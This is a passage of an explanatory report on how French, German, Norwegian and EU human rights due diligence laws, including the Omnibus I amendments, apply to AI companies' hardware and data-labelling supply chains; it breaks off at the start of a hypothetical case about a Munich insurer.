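# Human rights due diligence laws and the supply chains of AI hardware and data work

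## What due diligence laws require and how AI is supplied

Human rights due diligence is the continuing process of finding, preventing, ending and reporting harms to people in a company's own operations and supply chain. International bodies first recommended it as good practice. Since 2017 France, Germany, Norway and the European Union have made it a legal duty for large companies, partly because voluntary standards had, according to the campaign group Human Rights Watch, proved "inefficient".

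Human rights due diligence laws place the duty on the lead company, the large buyer at the top of a supply chain. Its direct suppliers are the firms that sell to it under a contract. Its indirect suppliers are firms further down the chain, with which it has no contract and whose names it often does not know. AI systems depend on many suppliers of both kinds, from cobalt mines and chip factories to offices where low-paid workers label text and images. Whether the laws reach those workplaces depends on what they require the buyer to do and how many contracts separate the buyer from the harm.

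### The steps of due diligence

The standard form of human rights due diligence comes from the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under Principle 17, a company should assess the harm it does or might do, act on the findings, track whether its response works, and communicate the result. Principle 22 adds remedy for people the company has already harmed. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states, later published a manual that sets out a similar process in six steps (OECD 2018). The company writes responsible conduct into its policies, identifies harms, prevents or ends them, tracks results, reports, and helps to repair the damage. The steps overlap in practice, and a company repeats them as its suppliers and circumstances change.

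The OECD uses "risk" to mean danger to people, the environment and society, whereas most companies use it to mean danger to themselves, such as a fine or a fall in sales. Under the OECD's definition, a mine can be its buyer's top priority even if the harm there never makes the news or costs the buyer money. A company that cannot address every harm at once may start with the most severe. The UN measures severity by how grave a harm is, how many people it affects and whether it can be undone.

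A company's responsibility depends on its part in the harm. A company that causes or contributes to a harm should stop doing so and help repair the damage. If a company played no part in a harm but the harm occurs in a supplier's work on its product, it should use its leverage, though it need not provide the remedy itself. Leverage is the UN's word for the power to change what the wrongdoer does. A company without leverage should try to gain some, for instance by joining with other buyers. If it cannot, it should consider ending the relationship, after weighing how that would affect the people concerned.

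Suppose a model developer pays an outsourcing firm in Nairobi to label violent text to train a filter. The developer's staff interview the labellers and learn that many of them sleep badly and that the fee leaves nothing for counselling. The developer set the fee, so it has contributed to the harm. It raises the fee, writes counselling into the contract, interviews the workers again six months later, publishes what it found and pays for the treatment of those already ill. Suppose instead that the fee was generous and the firm secretly passed the work to a cheap subcontractor. The developer should still press the firm to put things right, but the firms that did the harm should pay for treatment.

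None of this is legally binding by itself, but the EU due diligence directive, Directive (EU) 2024/1760, turns most of it into law, in much the same order. In its guidance on AI, the OECD (2026) matches Article 7 of the directive to the policy step, Articles 8 and 9 to identifying and ranking harms, Articles 10 and 11 to preventing and ending them, Article 12 to remedy, Article 15 to monitoring and Article 16 to an annual public statement. *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026), the amending law known as Omnibus I, has since somewhat weakened the requirement that due diligence be continuing. Under the amended rules, a company must review its measures at least every five years, instead of every year as in the 2024 text, and whenever it has reasonable grounds to think that the measures no longer work or that new risks have arisen.

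### Disclosure duties, import bans and due diligence duties

A disclosure duty requires a company to publish information. Under the California Transparency in Supply Chains Act of 2010, large retailers and manufacturers must post on their websites what they do to keep slavery and human trafficking out of their direct supply chains for tangible goods. A company that does very little complies if it says so. The United Kingdom's Modern Slavery Act 2015 even allows a company to state that it has taken no steps. Any consequences depend on how investors and customers react to what they read.

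Since 1930 the United States has banned imports made wholly or partly with forced labour, and the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act of 2021 targets goods from the Xinjiang region of China with the same ban. Such bans put pressure on importers quickly, because an importer can lose a shipment whether or not it knew of the abuse. But an importer can also comply by buying elsewhere, which may change nothing for the workers. *Human Rights in the AI Supply Chain* (Johnston, 2025), a survey of how such laws apply to AI companies, points out that the American bans lack the monitoring and reporting duties typical of due diligence laws. Customs officers can hold a server at a port, but they have no cargo to stop when labelled data crosses borders as files.

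Only a due diligence law requires a company to act on what it finds. Under the EU directive, a company that identifies a harm must take appropriate measures to prevent or end it, or face a fine. If those measures fail, it must as a last resort take on no new business with the supplier, suspend existing business where the contract allows, and adopt a stronger action plan if one has a reasonable prospect of success. The 2024 text went further, requiring the company to end the relationship in severe cases. Under Omnibus I, a company need not suspend business if doing so would cause manifestly more harm than the abuse itself, and it faces no penalty merely for continuing the relationship while it can reasonably expect the plan to work. A company that makes the required efforts can therefore comply even if the abuse continues.

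Some laws are hard to classify this way. Norway's Transparency Act sounds like a disclosure law but requires companies to carry out due diligence. The EU's 2017 conflict minerals regulation requires due diligence from importers of tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold, but not cobalt. Trade agreements can serve a similar purpose. García Esteban (2026), in *EU Trade Deals Must Uphold The Due Diligence Rules Europe Passed*, presents the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada as a template. Under that agreement, a single factory can lose its tariff preferences for denying workers freedom of association.

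### The laws in order of date

- March 2017: France passes its vigilance law. Large companies must publish and carry out a vigilance plan, and the courts enforce it.
- July 2021: Germany passes its Supply Chain Act. It takes effect in January 2023, and a federal office, BAFA, supervises compliance.
- July 2022: Norway's Transparency Act takes effect.
- June 2024: the EU adopts its due diligence directive, which member states must turn into national law.
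- 18 March 2026: Omnibus I enters into force and narrows the directive.
- 26 July 2028: the deadline for member states to pass their national laws.
- 26 July 2029: companies must begin to comply. Their annual statements follow, for financial years that start on or after 1 January 2030.

Older accounts give earlier compliance dates. Human Rights Watch, writing about the 2024 text, expected the largest companies to comply after three years and smaller ones over the following two. Omnibus I replaced those stages with a single date and removed most of the smaller companies from the law's scope. For EU companies, the new threshold is more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *EU Omnibus I Directive amending CSRD and CSDDD entered into force* (2026).

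As of December 2026, no company yet has obligations under the EU directive, so evidence of how such laws work in practice has to come from France, Germany and Norway. Van Rinsum (2026), in *Reformpaket der Koalition*, reported in July that Germany's governing coalition had agreed to limit the German law to a few large companies, 150 according to the headline. France and Germany must also align their laws with the directive by 2028, and Article 4 of the directive now stops member states from setting their own, different duties on finding, preventing and ending harms.

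### Who supplies whom in AI

The hardware branch begins with metals. Cobalt lines the wiring of some advanced chips and is used in some of the lithium-ion batteries that keep data centres running during power cuts. Circuit boards need tin for solder and tantalum for capacitors, chips use tungsten in their electrical contacts, and connectors often have a gold coating. None of these five metals is a rare earth, although Johnston, like many writers on AI, speaks of "rare earth metals". Mines sell ore to traders, who sell it to refiners. Much of the world's cobalt ore comes from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and most of the refining happens in China. Refiners mix ore from many mines, and after that nobody can tell from the metal itself where it came from.

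Refiners sell to the makers of batteries, solder, capacitors and chip materials, who supply server makers and fabs, the factories that make chips on silicon wafers. TSMC of Taiwan runs the leading fabs. It buys lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto the wafers, from ASML in the Netherlands, and makes chips for Nvidia, an American designer with no fab of its own. Server makers such as Foxconn and Quanta build Nvidia's chips into servers, and cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google buy the servers for their data centres. Many model developers own little of this equipment and rent computing instead, as OpenAI has from Microsoft and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. Google also designs chips and builds models.

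Johnston notes that this concentration in a few firms can help to focus regulation. But it also leaves buyers with fewer alternatives. Under the Guiding Principles, a business relationship is crucial when the supplier provides something essential that the buyer cannot reasonably get elsewhere. TSMC comes close to that for Nvidia, and a buyer that cannot credibly threaten to leave has less leverage over conditions in its supplier's factories and further up the supply chain.

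The supply chain for data work is shorter than the one for hardware. Data annotators are paid to label, rate or filter the data that developers use to train and test AI systems. They mark objects in photographs, remove abusive text, or choose the better of two chatbot answers. Some are employed by an outsourcing firm, work in its offices, and produce labels that the firm sells to the developer. Others are self-employed and are paid by the task through an online platform. Johnston's leading example is the criticism OpenAI faced in 2023 over low-wage workers in Kenya who processed violent text for ChatGPT. They were employed by Sama, an outsourcing firm under contract to OpenAI, so a single contract separated OpenAI from the workplace. The chain is longer when a developer hires a data vendor that recruits workers through a second platform or a local subcontractor.

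"Direct" and "indirect" therefore depend on whose purchases one follows.

| Buyer | Direct suppliers | Indirect suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | TSMC | ASML, refiners, mines |
| Microsoft, as a cloud company | Nvidia, server makers | TSMC, refiners, mines |
| OpenAI | Microsoft for computing; Sama for labels (2021–22) | Server makers, Nvidia, TSMC, refiners, mines; subcontractors of labelling firms |

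Official guidance also treats data work and hardware separately. The OECD's AI guidance counts annotation firms and chip makers among the suppliers of AI inputs, and it includes labour risks in annotation among those a developer should look for. It leaves mining and the manufacture of hardware components to separate guidance on minerals and electronics, so a developer that wanted to cover both data work and hardware would have to use several documents. Civil society groups wanted more from the AI guidance, and OECD Watch's *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* criticises the final text for failing to identify many of AI's human and environmental risks.

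### What each kind of evidence can show

The statutes settle whom a law binds and what it orders. They cannot show whether anyone obeys.

Field investigations, in which journalists, academics or campaigners visit a site, interview workers and collect payslips or photographs, are the best source on conditions there. A good investigation establishes what happened at one place and time. Investigators tend to go where they expect abuse, so their findings are a poor guide to how common it is. The link from the site to a particular AI company is often the weakest part of the evidence. Refineries mix minerals from different mines, which makes them harder to trace, and data annotators may know the client's name or only a project code.

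Human Rights Watch considers companies' own audits unreliable for detecting forced labour, child labour or harassment, and describes audit reports as often superficial and sometimes padded with stock language. Tracing suppliers in China may also become harder. García Esteban reports that new Chinese rules restrict the supply chain information that the EU directive requires.

In court cases, opponents can challenge the facts, and judges interpret duties that the statute left vague. But cases are few, they depend on claimants who can find a lawyer and the money to sue, and some end on a procedural point before the court considers the facts. Regulators' records of complaints, inquiries and fines cover more companies, but a year without fines might mean either that companies behaved well or that the regulator stopped looking. There is reason to suspect the latter in Germany, where *Lieferkettengesetz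 unter Druck*, a report by the public broadcaster's ZDFheute, accuses the economy ministry of systematically weakening checks by the regulator, BAFA.

Studies of the laws' effects compare companies before and after a law, or companies it covers with similar ones it does not. These comparisons come closest to showing that a law changed anything. But researchers can most easily measure what companies publish and where they buy, and these may change without affecting a miner's or an annotator's pay.

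## Which AI companies the laws bind

The French, German, Norwegian and EU due diligence laws apply across industries and have no special rules for AI. They cover a company if it is large enough and has the right tie to the country or the EU, such as a registered office, a branch or sales there. The four laws define size differently, so a model developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars may not be covered by a law that binds a regional German supermarket chain.

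### The size tests

The French vigilance law applies only to companies with their registered office in France. Such a company needs a vigilance plan if, at the end of two consecutive financial years, it and its French subsidiaries employ at least 5,000 people, or it and its subsidiaries worldwide employ at least 10,000. Turnover does not affect whether a company is covered. An American parent company has no duties of its own under this law, and its French subsidiary has them only if it reaches one of these thresholds, counting the employees of any subsidiaries it owns.

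The German Supply Chain Act applies to companies that have at least 1,000 employees in Germany and a head office, registered office or branch there, regardless of turnover. Workers in other countries count only if the company has posted them abroad from Germany.

Norway's Transparency Act has a far lower threshold. A company counts as large if it exceeds two of three limits: sales of NOK 70 million (about €6 million), a balance sheet of NOK 35 million, and an average of 50 full-time employees. A foreign company must also sell goods or services in Norway and be liable to tax under Norwegian domestic law. Johnston explains that in practice this means having a fixed place of business there, such as an office or a factory.

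The EU due diligence directive covers EU companies that exceed thresholds for both worldwide employees and worldwide turnover. The 2024 text set these at 1,000 employees and €450 million, and the EU raised them to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in Omnibus I. Companies from outside the EU need to meet only a turnover threshold, which counts turnover earned inside the EU and also rose from €450 million to €1.5 billion. The directive also covers the parent of a group that reaches the thresholds as a whole, and a separate, lower test applies to franchise and licensing businesses.

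A company must meet the conditions for two consecutive financial years. For foreign companies, the turnover that counts is from the year before last, so the 2027 accounts matter for a company facing the duties when they begin in July 2029.

The directive is easier on a European AI developer than on an American one, because EU companies must meet both a revenue and a staff threshold to be covered, while foreign companies need only meet the revenue threshold. If each developer earned €2 billion a year in the EU and had 2,000 employees, only the American company would have due diligence duties. Software companies earn a lot per employee, so the staff threshold could exclude a successful European developer for years.

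Supporters of the higher thresholds wanted to cut administrative costs and make European firms more competitive. However, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CSDDD)*, a running record of the dispute, notes that more than 200 companies and investors, including Allianz, H&M and Nestlé, urged the EU not to weaken its sustainability rules. By 26 July 2031 the European Commission must report on whether to return to the thresholds of 1,000 employees and €450 million, and whether to add companies in high-risk sectors.

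### Eleven companies

The table applies the four tests to companies at different points in the AI supply chain. Teleperformance is a French outsourcing group whose services include content moderation and data annotation, and Appen is an Australian company that specializes in annotation. Johnston supplies the German staff numbers for Microsoft and Google, Alphabet's regional revenue, and the revenue figures for OpenAI and Anthropic. The other figures come from the companies' accounts and public statements. Most date from 2023 to 2025, and the model developers have grown quickly since.

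| Company | Relevant figures | France | Germany | Norway | EU directive (from July 2029) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About 3,000 staff in Germany (2023) | Not bound | Bound | Bound | Bound |
| Alphabet (Google) | Over 2,500 staff in Germany (2021); $102 billion revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa (2024) | Not bound | Bound | Bound | Bound |
| Amazon | Tens of thousands of staff in Germany; over 20,000 in France | Uncertain, likely | Bound | Uncertain | Bound |
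| Nvidia | No published EU revenue | Not bound | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain, likely |
| TSMC | $90 billion revenue, 3–4% from Europe, the Middle East and Africa (2024) | Not bound | Uncertain | Not bound | Uncertain, likely |
| ASML | €28 billion revenue; over 40,000 staff (2024) | Not bound | Uncertain | Not bound | Bound |
| OpenAI | Annualised revenue of $10 billion (June 2025) | Not bound | Not bound | Not bound | Uncertain, likely |
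| Anthropic | Projected revenue of up to $34.5 billion for 2027 | Not bound | Not bound | Not bound | Uncertain, likely |
| Mistral | A few hundred staff (2025) | Not bound | Not bound | Not bound | Not bound |
| Teleperformance | €10 billion revenue; nearly 500,000 staff (2024) | Bound | Uncertain, likely | Uncertain | Bound |
| Appen | $235 million revenue (2024) | Not bound | Not bound | Not bound | Not bound |

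Alphabet clearly exceeds the EU directive's revenue threshold of €1.5 billion. Its revenue from the region that includes the EU is $102 billion, or about €89 billion at $1.15 to the euro, so the directive would bind it even if 98% of those sales took place outside the EU. In 2021, Google's staff in Germany was two and a half times the German law's threshold.

OpenAI is harder to classify because it does not publish its European revenue. Its annualised revenue in June 2025 was $10 billion, or about €8.7 billion. It needed to earn 5% of that in the EU to pass the old threshold of €450 million, and 17% to pass the new one. Alphabet earned about 29% of its 2024 revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, so a 17% share from the EU alone was possible for OpenAI in 2025 but far from certain. At revenue of $20 billion a year, the share needed to pass the new threshold falls below 9%.

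By the same calculation, Anthropic would need to earn 5% of its revenue in the EU, if its total revenue reaches the $34.5 billion that it projected in early 2025 for 2027. It would probably meet that share, since it sells to businesses across Europe. Anthropic's move to the stock market in 2026 may not reveal its EU revenue, because American accounting rules require companies to report domestic and foreign revenue separately but do not require a figure for the EU.

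Nvidia probably passes too, but it is hard to establish where its sales take place. Its accounts for the year to January 2025 sort revenue by the customer's billing location and give separate figures for the United States, Singapore, Taiwan and China, but not for Europe. Much of what Nvidia sells goes first to server makers in Asia, so a chip can end up in a Frankfurt data centre without adding to Nvidia's EU turnover. TSMC's revenue from the region that includes the EU is at least $2.7 billion, which is above the threshold, but that figure also covers countries outside the EU.

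General outsourcing groups that do data work are larger than the specialists, so these laws are more likely to cover them. Teleperformance exceeds every French and EU threshold many times over. Appen's entire worldwide revenue is about 14% of the EU threshold, and it would have fallen below the old threshold too. Firms that only do annotation are mostly too small for any of these laws except possibly Norway's, so their workers depend on the duties of the firms' clients.

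### What Johnston's findings rest on

Johnston's article is the most detailed legal analysis of how these laws apply to AI developers, but he wrote it before the EU raised its thresholds. He concluded that Microsoft and Alphabet come under the EU directive and the German and Norwegian laws. He found that OpenAI and Anthropic come under neither national law, because they lacked 1,000 employees in Germany and a sufficient physical presence in Norway. The new EU thresholds do not affect his findings on the national laws, though those findings describe the companies as they were in 2025.

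His other EU conclusions rest on the €450 million threshold and need redoing, because the figure is now more than three times as high. He thought OpenAI might already have passed the old threshold, and that both developers would otherwise "likely cross that threshold soon". He faulted both for falling short of their pending duties. OpenAI had published a code of conduct for suppliers without data on whether suppliers followed it, and he could find no such code at Anthropic. He also rated the directive moderately high for the range of AI companies it covers, partly because of the €450 million figure. His prediction about the two developers may still come true, since their revenue has grown so fast, but smaller developers that could have expected to come under the 2024 text now need much more revenue to do so.

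He is more critical of the German test, arguing that the number of employees in one country is a poor measure of an AI company's power. He suggests a threshold based on turnover or number of users instead. He acknowledges that German lawmakers may have chosen the narrow test to limit their law's reach abroad.

### How many companies remain

SOMO, a Dutch organisation that researches multinational corporations, keeps the best public list of companies under the EU directive. According to its *Updated Datahub shows 1,400 corporate groups covered by weakened CSDDD*, 2,907 companies in 1,447 corporate groups meet the new thresholds. Of those groups, 974 have their headquarters in the EU, 71% fewer than under the 2024 text. The United States has 182, more than any EU country except Germany, which has 280.

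SOMO's *CSDDD Datahub* (2025) lists Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Oracle and ASML. It also lists companies with less obvious roles in the AI supply chain: the chip makers NXP and Analog Devices; Arista, which makes network switches for data centres; and Accenture, a consulting group that also sells data-labelling services. So the cut mostly removed mid-sized companies, and the largest buyers of AI hardware remain on the list.

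Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Appen are not on SOMO's list. This is consistent with the arithmetic for Mistral and Appen, but it is weak evidence that the other three fall below the threshold. SOMO works from company registries and a commercial database, and most foreign companies do not report what they earn in the EU. It finds foreign groups mainly through the accounts of their EU subsidiaries, so a company that sells to Europeans directly from California could pass the threshold without appearing in those accounts.

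### Avoidance through corporate structure

If a law applies only to companies with a certain number of employees in one country, a company may be able to stay below that threshold. An AI developer can serve all its customers in Germany from Dublin or San Francisco. Johnston points out that a developer can avoid the German law by having no physical presence in the country, though he names no company that has stayed out of Germany for that reason.

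Whether a law binds a company also depends on how its group is structured. Under the German law, a parent company's headcount includes the German staff of all its subsidiaries, but a subsidiary's headcount does not include the staff of its sister companies. For example, an American developer might own two German companies with 700 employees each. If it owns both through a German parent company, that parent has 1,400 employees and the law binds it. If the American developer owns each one directly and has no seat or branch of its own in Germany, the law as worded binds no company in the group. The French law has a similar gap, since it counts the staff of a company in France and its subsidiaries but not the staff of its sister companies.

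Outsourcing also keeps a company's headcount down, even when the company isn't trying to avoid the laws. The Kenyan workers who labelled text for OpenAI were employed by Sama, so they weren't counted as OpenAI employees. Self-employed annotators on online platforms may not count towards any company's headcount. Appen has described having more than a million freelance contributors, while its own staff is a tiny fraction of that number.

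The EU's turnover test for foreign companies is harder to avoid. A company cannot get below it by moving staff or by splitting sales among subsidiaries, because the test counts the whole group's sales. Johnston wondered whether a company might use the directive's exemption for holding companies, which only own shares and take no part in running the business. Under the amended text, though, a holding company can get the exemption only if it designates an EU subsidiary to carry out the duties for the whole group and gives it the money, information and legal authority to do so. The holding company also remains jointly liable. To escape the directive, a foreign company would have to give up European sales, which few AI companies would do to save the cost of due diligence.

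### Germany's plan to adopt the EU thresholds

In July 2026, the German coalition agreed to narrow the Supply Chain Act as part of a reform package. Van Rinsum reported that the agreement commits Germany to adopting the EU directive "one to one", including its size tests. The Social Democrats had opposed this and lost to their Christian Democrat partners, who had also pushed for weaker rules at EU level. The Act's threshold of 1,000 employees stands until parliament changes the law.

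The lawyer Robert Grabosch estimated the effect of the change in *Umsetzung der Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive nach der Omnibus-I-Richtlinie* (2026), an opinion for Initiative Lieferkettengesetz, an alliance of groups that campaigned for the German law. He estimates that the law now covers about 2,900 German companies, or roughly 4,800 with foreign companies included. Only about 150 companies with headquarters in Germany would remain, a fall of 95%. Had Germany adopted the directive's original thresholds, the fall would have been 66%. SOMO counts 280 German groups, and Grabosch elsewhere estimates 276 companies, so the exact number is uncertain, but the scale of the cut is not in dispute.

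Replacing the German test with the EU one could bring some AI companies under the rules and release others. Microsoft and Google, which now have duties in Germany because of their staff there, would have them because of their EU sales instead. A foreign developer without a German office could be covered for the first time. The companies released would be middle-sized. For example, TSMC and its European partners expect to employ about 2,000 people at the fab they are building in Dresden, which is enough to bring its operating company under the present German law but well short of the EU threshold of 5,000. If Germany adopted the EU test unchanged, the fab would have no due diligence duties of its own unless TSMC passed the turnover test as a group.

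The directive does not require Germany to raise its size threshold. Article 4 bans diverging national duties, but the ban does not cover the size tests, so a member state may keep a threshold lower than the directive's. It is disputed whether Germany may raise its own.

Article 1(2) of the 2024 directive was a non-regression clause, under which the directive "shall not constitute grounds for reducing the level of protection" in national law. Some lawyers read this as a ban on lowering protection, and argued that a law that binds far fewer companies necessarily protects fewer people. Others, drawing on judgments of the EU Court of Justice about similar clauses, argued that a government could still weaken its law if it gave its real reasons instead of citing the directive. They added that the directive aims at equal conditions for companies across the EU, which is easier to achieve if every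 state has the same threshold.

Omnibus I largely settled that argument in the government's favour. A new second sentence allows member states to adjust their existing due diligence laws, "in particular their scope", to align them with the directive. It covers the French vigilance law as well as the German one. Grabosch thinks the sentence contradicts the directive's purpose, but he concedes that its wording is clear and that the clause is no longer an obstacle for Germany.

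He looks for limits elsewhere, and his best argument rests on the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a UN treaty that Germany has ratified. The treaty requires a state that deliberately lowers its protection of labour or health rights to weigh the alternatives and justify the step. In his view, general appeals to competitiveness and less bureaucracy do not justify it. He notes that in November 2025 the European Ombudswoman criticised the Commission for proposing Omnibus I without an impact assessment. He makes a similar argument from the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which requires limits on rights to be necessary and proportionate.

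His third argument is more speculative. In the 2021 *Repubblika* case, about the appointment of judges in Malta, the Court of Justice held that a member state may not reduce its protection of the rule of law. Grabosch suggests that the same rule might apply to human rights. His opponents reply that a case about judges is not relevant to how a state implements a directive. No court has decided the point.

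Before Omnibus I, the German Institute for Human Rights offered a further reply to all three arguments, suggesting that newly bound companies in other member states might make up for those that drop out in Germany. Grabosch answers that Germany would be choosing to narrow its law and must justify that separately, and that after a 95% cut the new companies elsewhere could hardly make up the difference.

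Grabosch wrote for a client with a clear interest in the outcome, and he presents several of his conclusions as only probable. The treaty argument seems sound but offers little practical protection. A person who believes that Germany has violated the covenant must normally go through the German courts before complaining to a UN committee, whose findings do not bind the German parliament.

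## How far down the supply chain the duties run

The laws differ in which suppliers a company must look into once it meets the size test. Under French law, this depends on how lasting the business relationship is, and under German law, mostly on whether the two firms have a contract. The Norwegian and EU laws cover the whole chain but let a company concentrate on the worst risks.

### Four rules on distance

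A French vigilance plan must cover the company itself, the companies it controls, and the subcontractors and suppliers with which there is an "established commercial relationship". French judges knew the phrase from older disputes about buyers who dropped a supplier without notice. They look for regular, stable dealings that the supplier could expect to continue, with or without a written contract. A labelling firm that has filled monthly orders for three years would qualify, but one that did a single two-week job probably would not.

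The French statute does not specify which firm must maintain the lasting relationship with a supplier. If it has to be the lead company or a company it controls, the plan covers only their direct suppliers. If each firm in the chain only needs a lasting relationship with the next, the plan can extend as far as a mine. Lawyers disagree on this, but the law's history favours the wider reading, since its sponsors cited the 2013 collapse of the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh, where subcontractors were sewing clothes for Western brands.

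The German Supply Chain Act, the Bundestag's *Act on Corporate Due Diligence Obligations in Supply Chains* (2021), defines the supply chain as everything from the extraction of raw materials to delivery to the end customer. At least once a year, a company must analyse the risks in its own business and at its direct suppliers. It must do so for an indirect supplier only when it has "substantiated knowledge", meaning actual indications that a violation there is possible. It must then analyse the risk without delay, take preventive measures, draw up a plan to end or reduce the harm, and update its public policy statement.

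The government's explanatory notes to the Act define "actual indications" fairly widely, to include reports of poor conditions in a region, earlier incidents at the supplier, and even the supplier's membership of an industry with particular risks. Taken literally, the last item would mean that every buyer of cobalt batteries has substantiated knowledge about Congolese mines. But a company can answer that it does not know whether its cobalt came from there, and a company that has never asked its suppliers where they buy will seldom come across an indication it has to act on.

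The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Exploring substantiated knowledge in the German Supply Chain Act* gives a rough idea of how many allegations depend on this trigger. Of those it examined, 17% concerned direct suppliers and 10% indirect ones, and for another 21% the stage was unclear. The true share for indirect suppliers is probably above 10%, because outsiders can rarely connect a distant workshop with a German brand. The Centre warns that companies focused on collecting compliance statements from every direct supplier may neglect worse risks further down the chain.

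The contract decides who is a direct supplier. According to the German government's *FAQ on the Supply Chain Act* (CSR in Deutschland, 2025), a firm that ships goods straight to the buyer is still an indirect supplier if its contract is with someone else. But if a company sets up an intermediary to escape its duties under the Act, the firm behind the intermediary counts as a direct supplier. Outsourcing for ordinary business reasons does not trigger this rule.

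Norway's Transparency Act defines the supply chain as every supplier and subcontractor, direct or indirect, whose goods, services or other inputs go into what a company sells, starting with raw materials. Companies must carry out due diligence along that chain, in proportion to their size and to the severity and likelihood of harm. They must also do so for "business partners", which supply them directly but contribute nothing to the product, such as office cleaners. Anyone may write to a company and ask how it deals with a particular harm, and the company normally has three weeks to answer.

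The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760* (2026), as now consolidated, uses the term "chain of activities", which on the supply side covers extraction, manufacture, transport and the "development of the product or the service". This includes mines and chip fabs. "Development" also fits data annotation well, which is useful because, as Johnston observes, many supply chain laws concentrate on physical goods and neglect services. An indirect partner is included even if it supplies only a tiny part of the product's value.

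The EU chain is much shorter on the customer side. It includes firms that distribute, transport or store a product on the company's behalf, but the recitals of the 2024 text (Council of the EU, 2024) exclude partners downstream of a service. Under this law, a developer that sells access to a chatbot must therefore look into how the people who label its data are treated, but not into what its customers do with the chatbot.

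### What Omnibus I did to risk assessment

The European Commission had proposed limiting the duties to a company's own operations, its subsidiaries and its direct partners, according to *CSDDD* (2026), a summary by the law firm Noerr. The final text keeps the whole chain but requires less investigation.

Under the 2024 text, a company had to map its operations and those of its partners. It now carries out a "scoping exercise" to find the general areas where harm is most likely and most severe, using only reasonably available information. Under the recitals to Omnibus I, companies need not look for harms firm by firm at this stage and, as a rule, should not send questions to their partners. They then assess in depth only the areas they identified.

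During the in-depth assessment, a company may ask a partner only for information the company needs. If the partner has fewer than 5,000 employees, the company may ask only when it cannot reasonably get the information elsewhere, for instance from independent reports, industry schemes or its own files. This second limit protects most specialist annotation firms but not TSMC, which has more than 80,000 employees. Only the annotation firm holds its payroll records, so a buyer can usually justify asking about wages. But the buyer must be ready to give that justification, and a cautious purchasing department may prefer not to ask.

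The directive lets a partner keep its trade secrets, but makes an exception for the names of its own suppliers and for essential information needed to find harm, if the buyer can show that it needs them. So a developer could not refuse to name its annotation firms to such a buyer simply because it considers the list confidential.

The amended Article 8 also lets a company start with its direct partners when harms in several areas are "equally likely to occur or equally severe". If unpaid overtime at a direct partner's call centre is as likely as child labour at a mine, a literal reading of the "or" allows the company to assess the call centre first, although the harm at the mine is much more severe. Germany, with Dutch support, put a statement into the minutes of the Council of the EU that the harms must be both equally likely and equally severe, because the directive elsewhere always joins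 likelihood and severity with "and". This reading fits Article 9, which ranks harms by severity and likelihood together, but the two governments' statement does not bind a court.

A company that searches properly but misses a harm faces no penalty for it. Grabosch, the lawyer who advised the German campaign groups, still considers the EU rule broader than the German one, because scoping must cover the entire chain while the yearly German analysis must cover only direct suppliers. He is right about the wording, but how much broader the rule is in practice will depend on what companies treat as "reasonably available", and the recitals give them some freedom to decide that.

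Workers and others affected by a harm in the chain can also complain to the lead company under Article 14, as can unions and campaign groups on their behalf. If the complaint is well founded, the harm counts as identified and the company must act on it, whatever its scoping exercise found. But a labeller who knows the client only by a project code cannot tell which company to complain to.

### Which rights count

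France's law has no list. It refers to severe violations of human rights, health and safety, and the environment. Norway's protects the rights in the main UN and labour treaties along with "decent working conditions", which include a living wage. The German Act and the EU directive both have detailed lists, and for miners, factory workers and annotators these entries matter most:

| Subject | German Supply Chain Act | EU directive |
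|---|---|---|
| Child labour | No work below school-leaving age or, as a rule, under 15; no hazardous work under 18 | The same, plus children's rights to health, education and protection from exploitation |
| Forced labour | Forbidden, along with slavery and similar practices | The same |
| Safety | Local safety law; names excessive physical and mental fatigue | Safe and healthy conditions under a UN treaty; does not name fatigue |
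| Pay | An adequate living wage, at least the local minimum wage | A living wage for employees and a living income for the self-employed |
| Unions | Freedom to form and join unions; strikes and bargaining as local law allows | The same freedoms, with no reference to local law on strikes and bargaining |
| Housing | Not listed | Adequate housing where the employer provides it |

The difference on pay between the German and EU entries could affect the most people, because many platform annotators and Congolese cobalt diggers are self-employed. Grabosch reports that some lawyers think the German entry does not cover the self-employed. The EU entry expressly covers them.

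The German Act is more explicit about mental strain. An annotation firm that makes people read violent text for nine hours with few breaks could violate the Act's ban on excessive mental fatigue, if local safety law requires employers to protect workers from it. Trauma from the content is a harder case because it is a different injury from fatigue. But the Act covers any work-related health hazard that arises from a breach of local safety law, and Kenya's Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to protect their workers' health.

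Under the EU directive, a lawyer would start with the right to safe and healthy working conditions. If that failed, the directive also protects rights that it doesn't list but that appear in the treaties it names, if the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm. After the 2023 reports about Kenyan labellers, a developer could hardly argue that such harm was unforeseeable. The equivalent provision in German law is narrower because it requires a violation that is both particularly serious and obviously unlawful.

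Grabosch argues that Germany must stop relying on local safety law and refer mainly to two conventions of the International Labour Organization, the UN agency for labour standards. This is less certain than he suggests, because the directive's annex lists neither convention, and the 2024 recitals provide for adding them only once every member state has ratified them.

On unions, the reference to local law matters most in China, where the only lawful unions belong to a state-controlled federation. A factory there that blocks an independent union complies with local law but violates the international standard. Grabosch believes the German Act already applies the international standard to the freedom to organise. But the Act's wording on strikes and bargaining refers to local law. The Act is wider than the EU list on discrimination because it names age, disability and sexual orientation, which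 the EU list does not.

### A German insurer buys a chatbot

A hypothetical insurer in Munich has 12,000 employees and a turnover of €20 billion. It has a branch in Oslo and owns a French insurance company with 6,000 employees, so each of the four laws binds some part of the group. The parent and the French company each sign a two-year contract with a model developer for a chatbot that drafts replies to customers' claims.

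The developer's direct suppliers are a cloud company and a labelling firm in Nairobi. The cloud company's supply chain runs through a server maker, Nvidia, a TSMC fab, a materials supplier, a refiner and a trader to a cobalt mine. If tiers are counted by contracts from the insurer, the developer is in tier 1 and the mine in tier 9. The table gives the most likely result for each link.

| Tier | Firm | France | Germany | Norway | EU (from July 2029) |
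|---|---|---|---|---|---|
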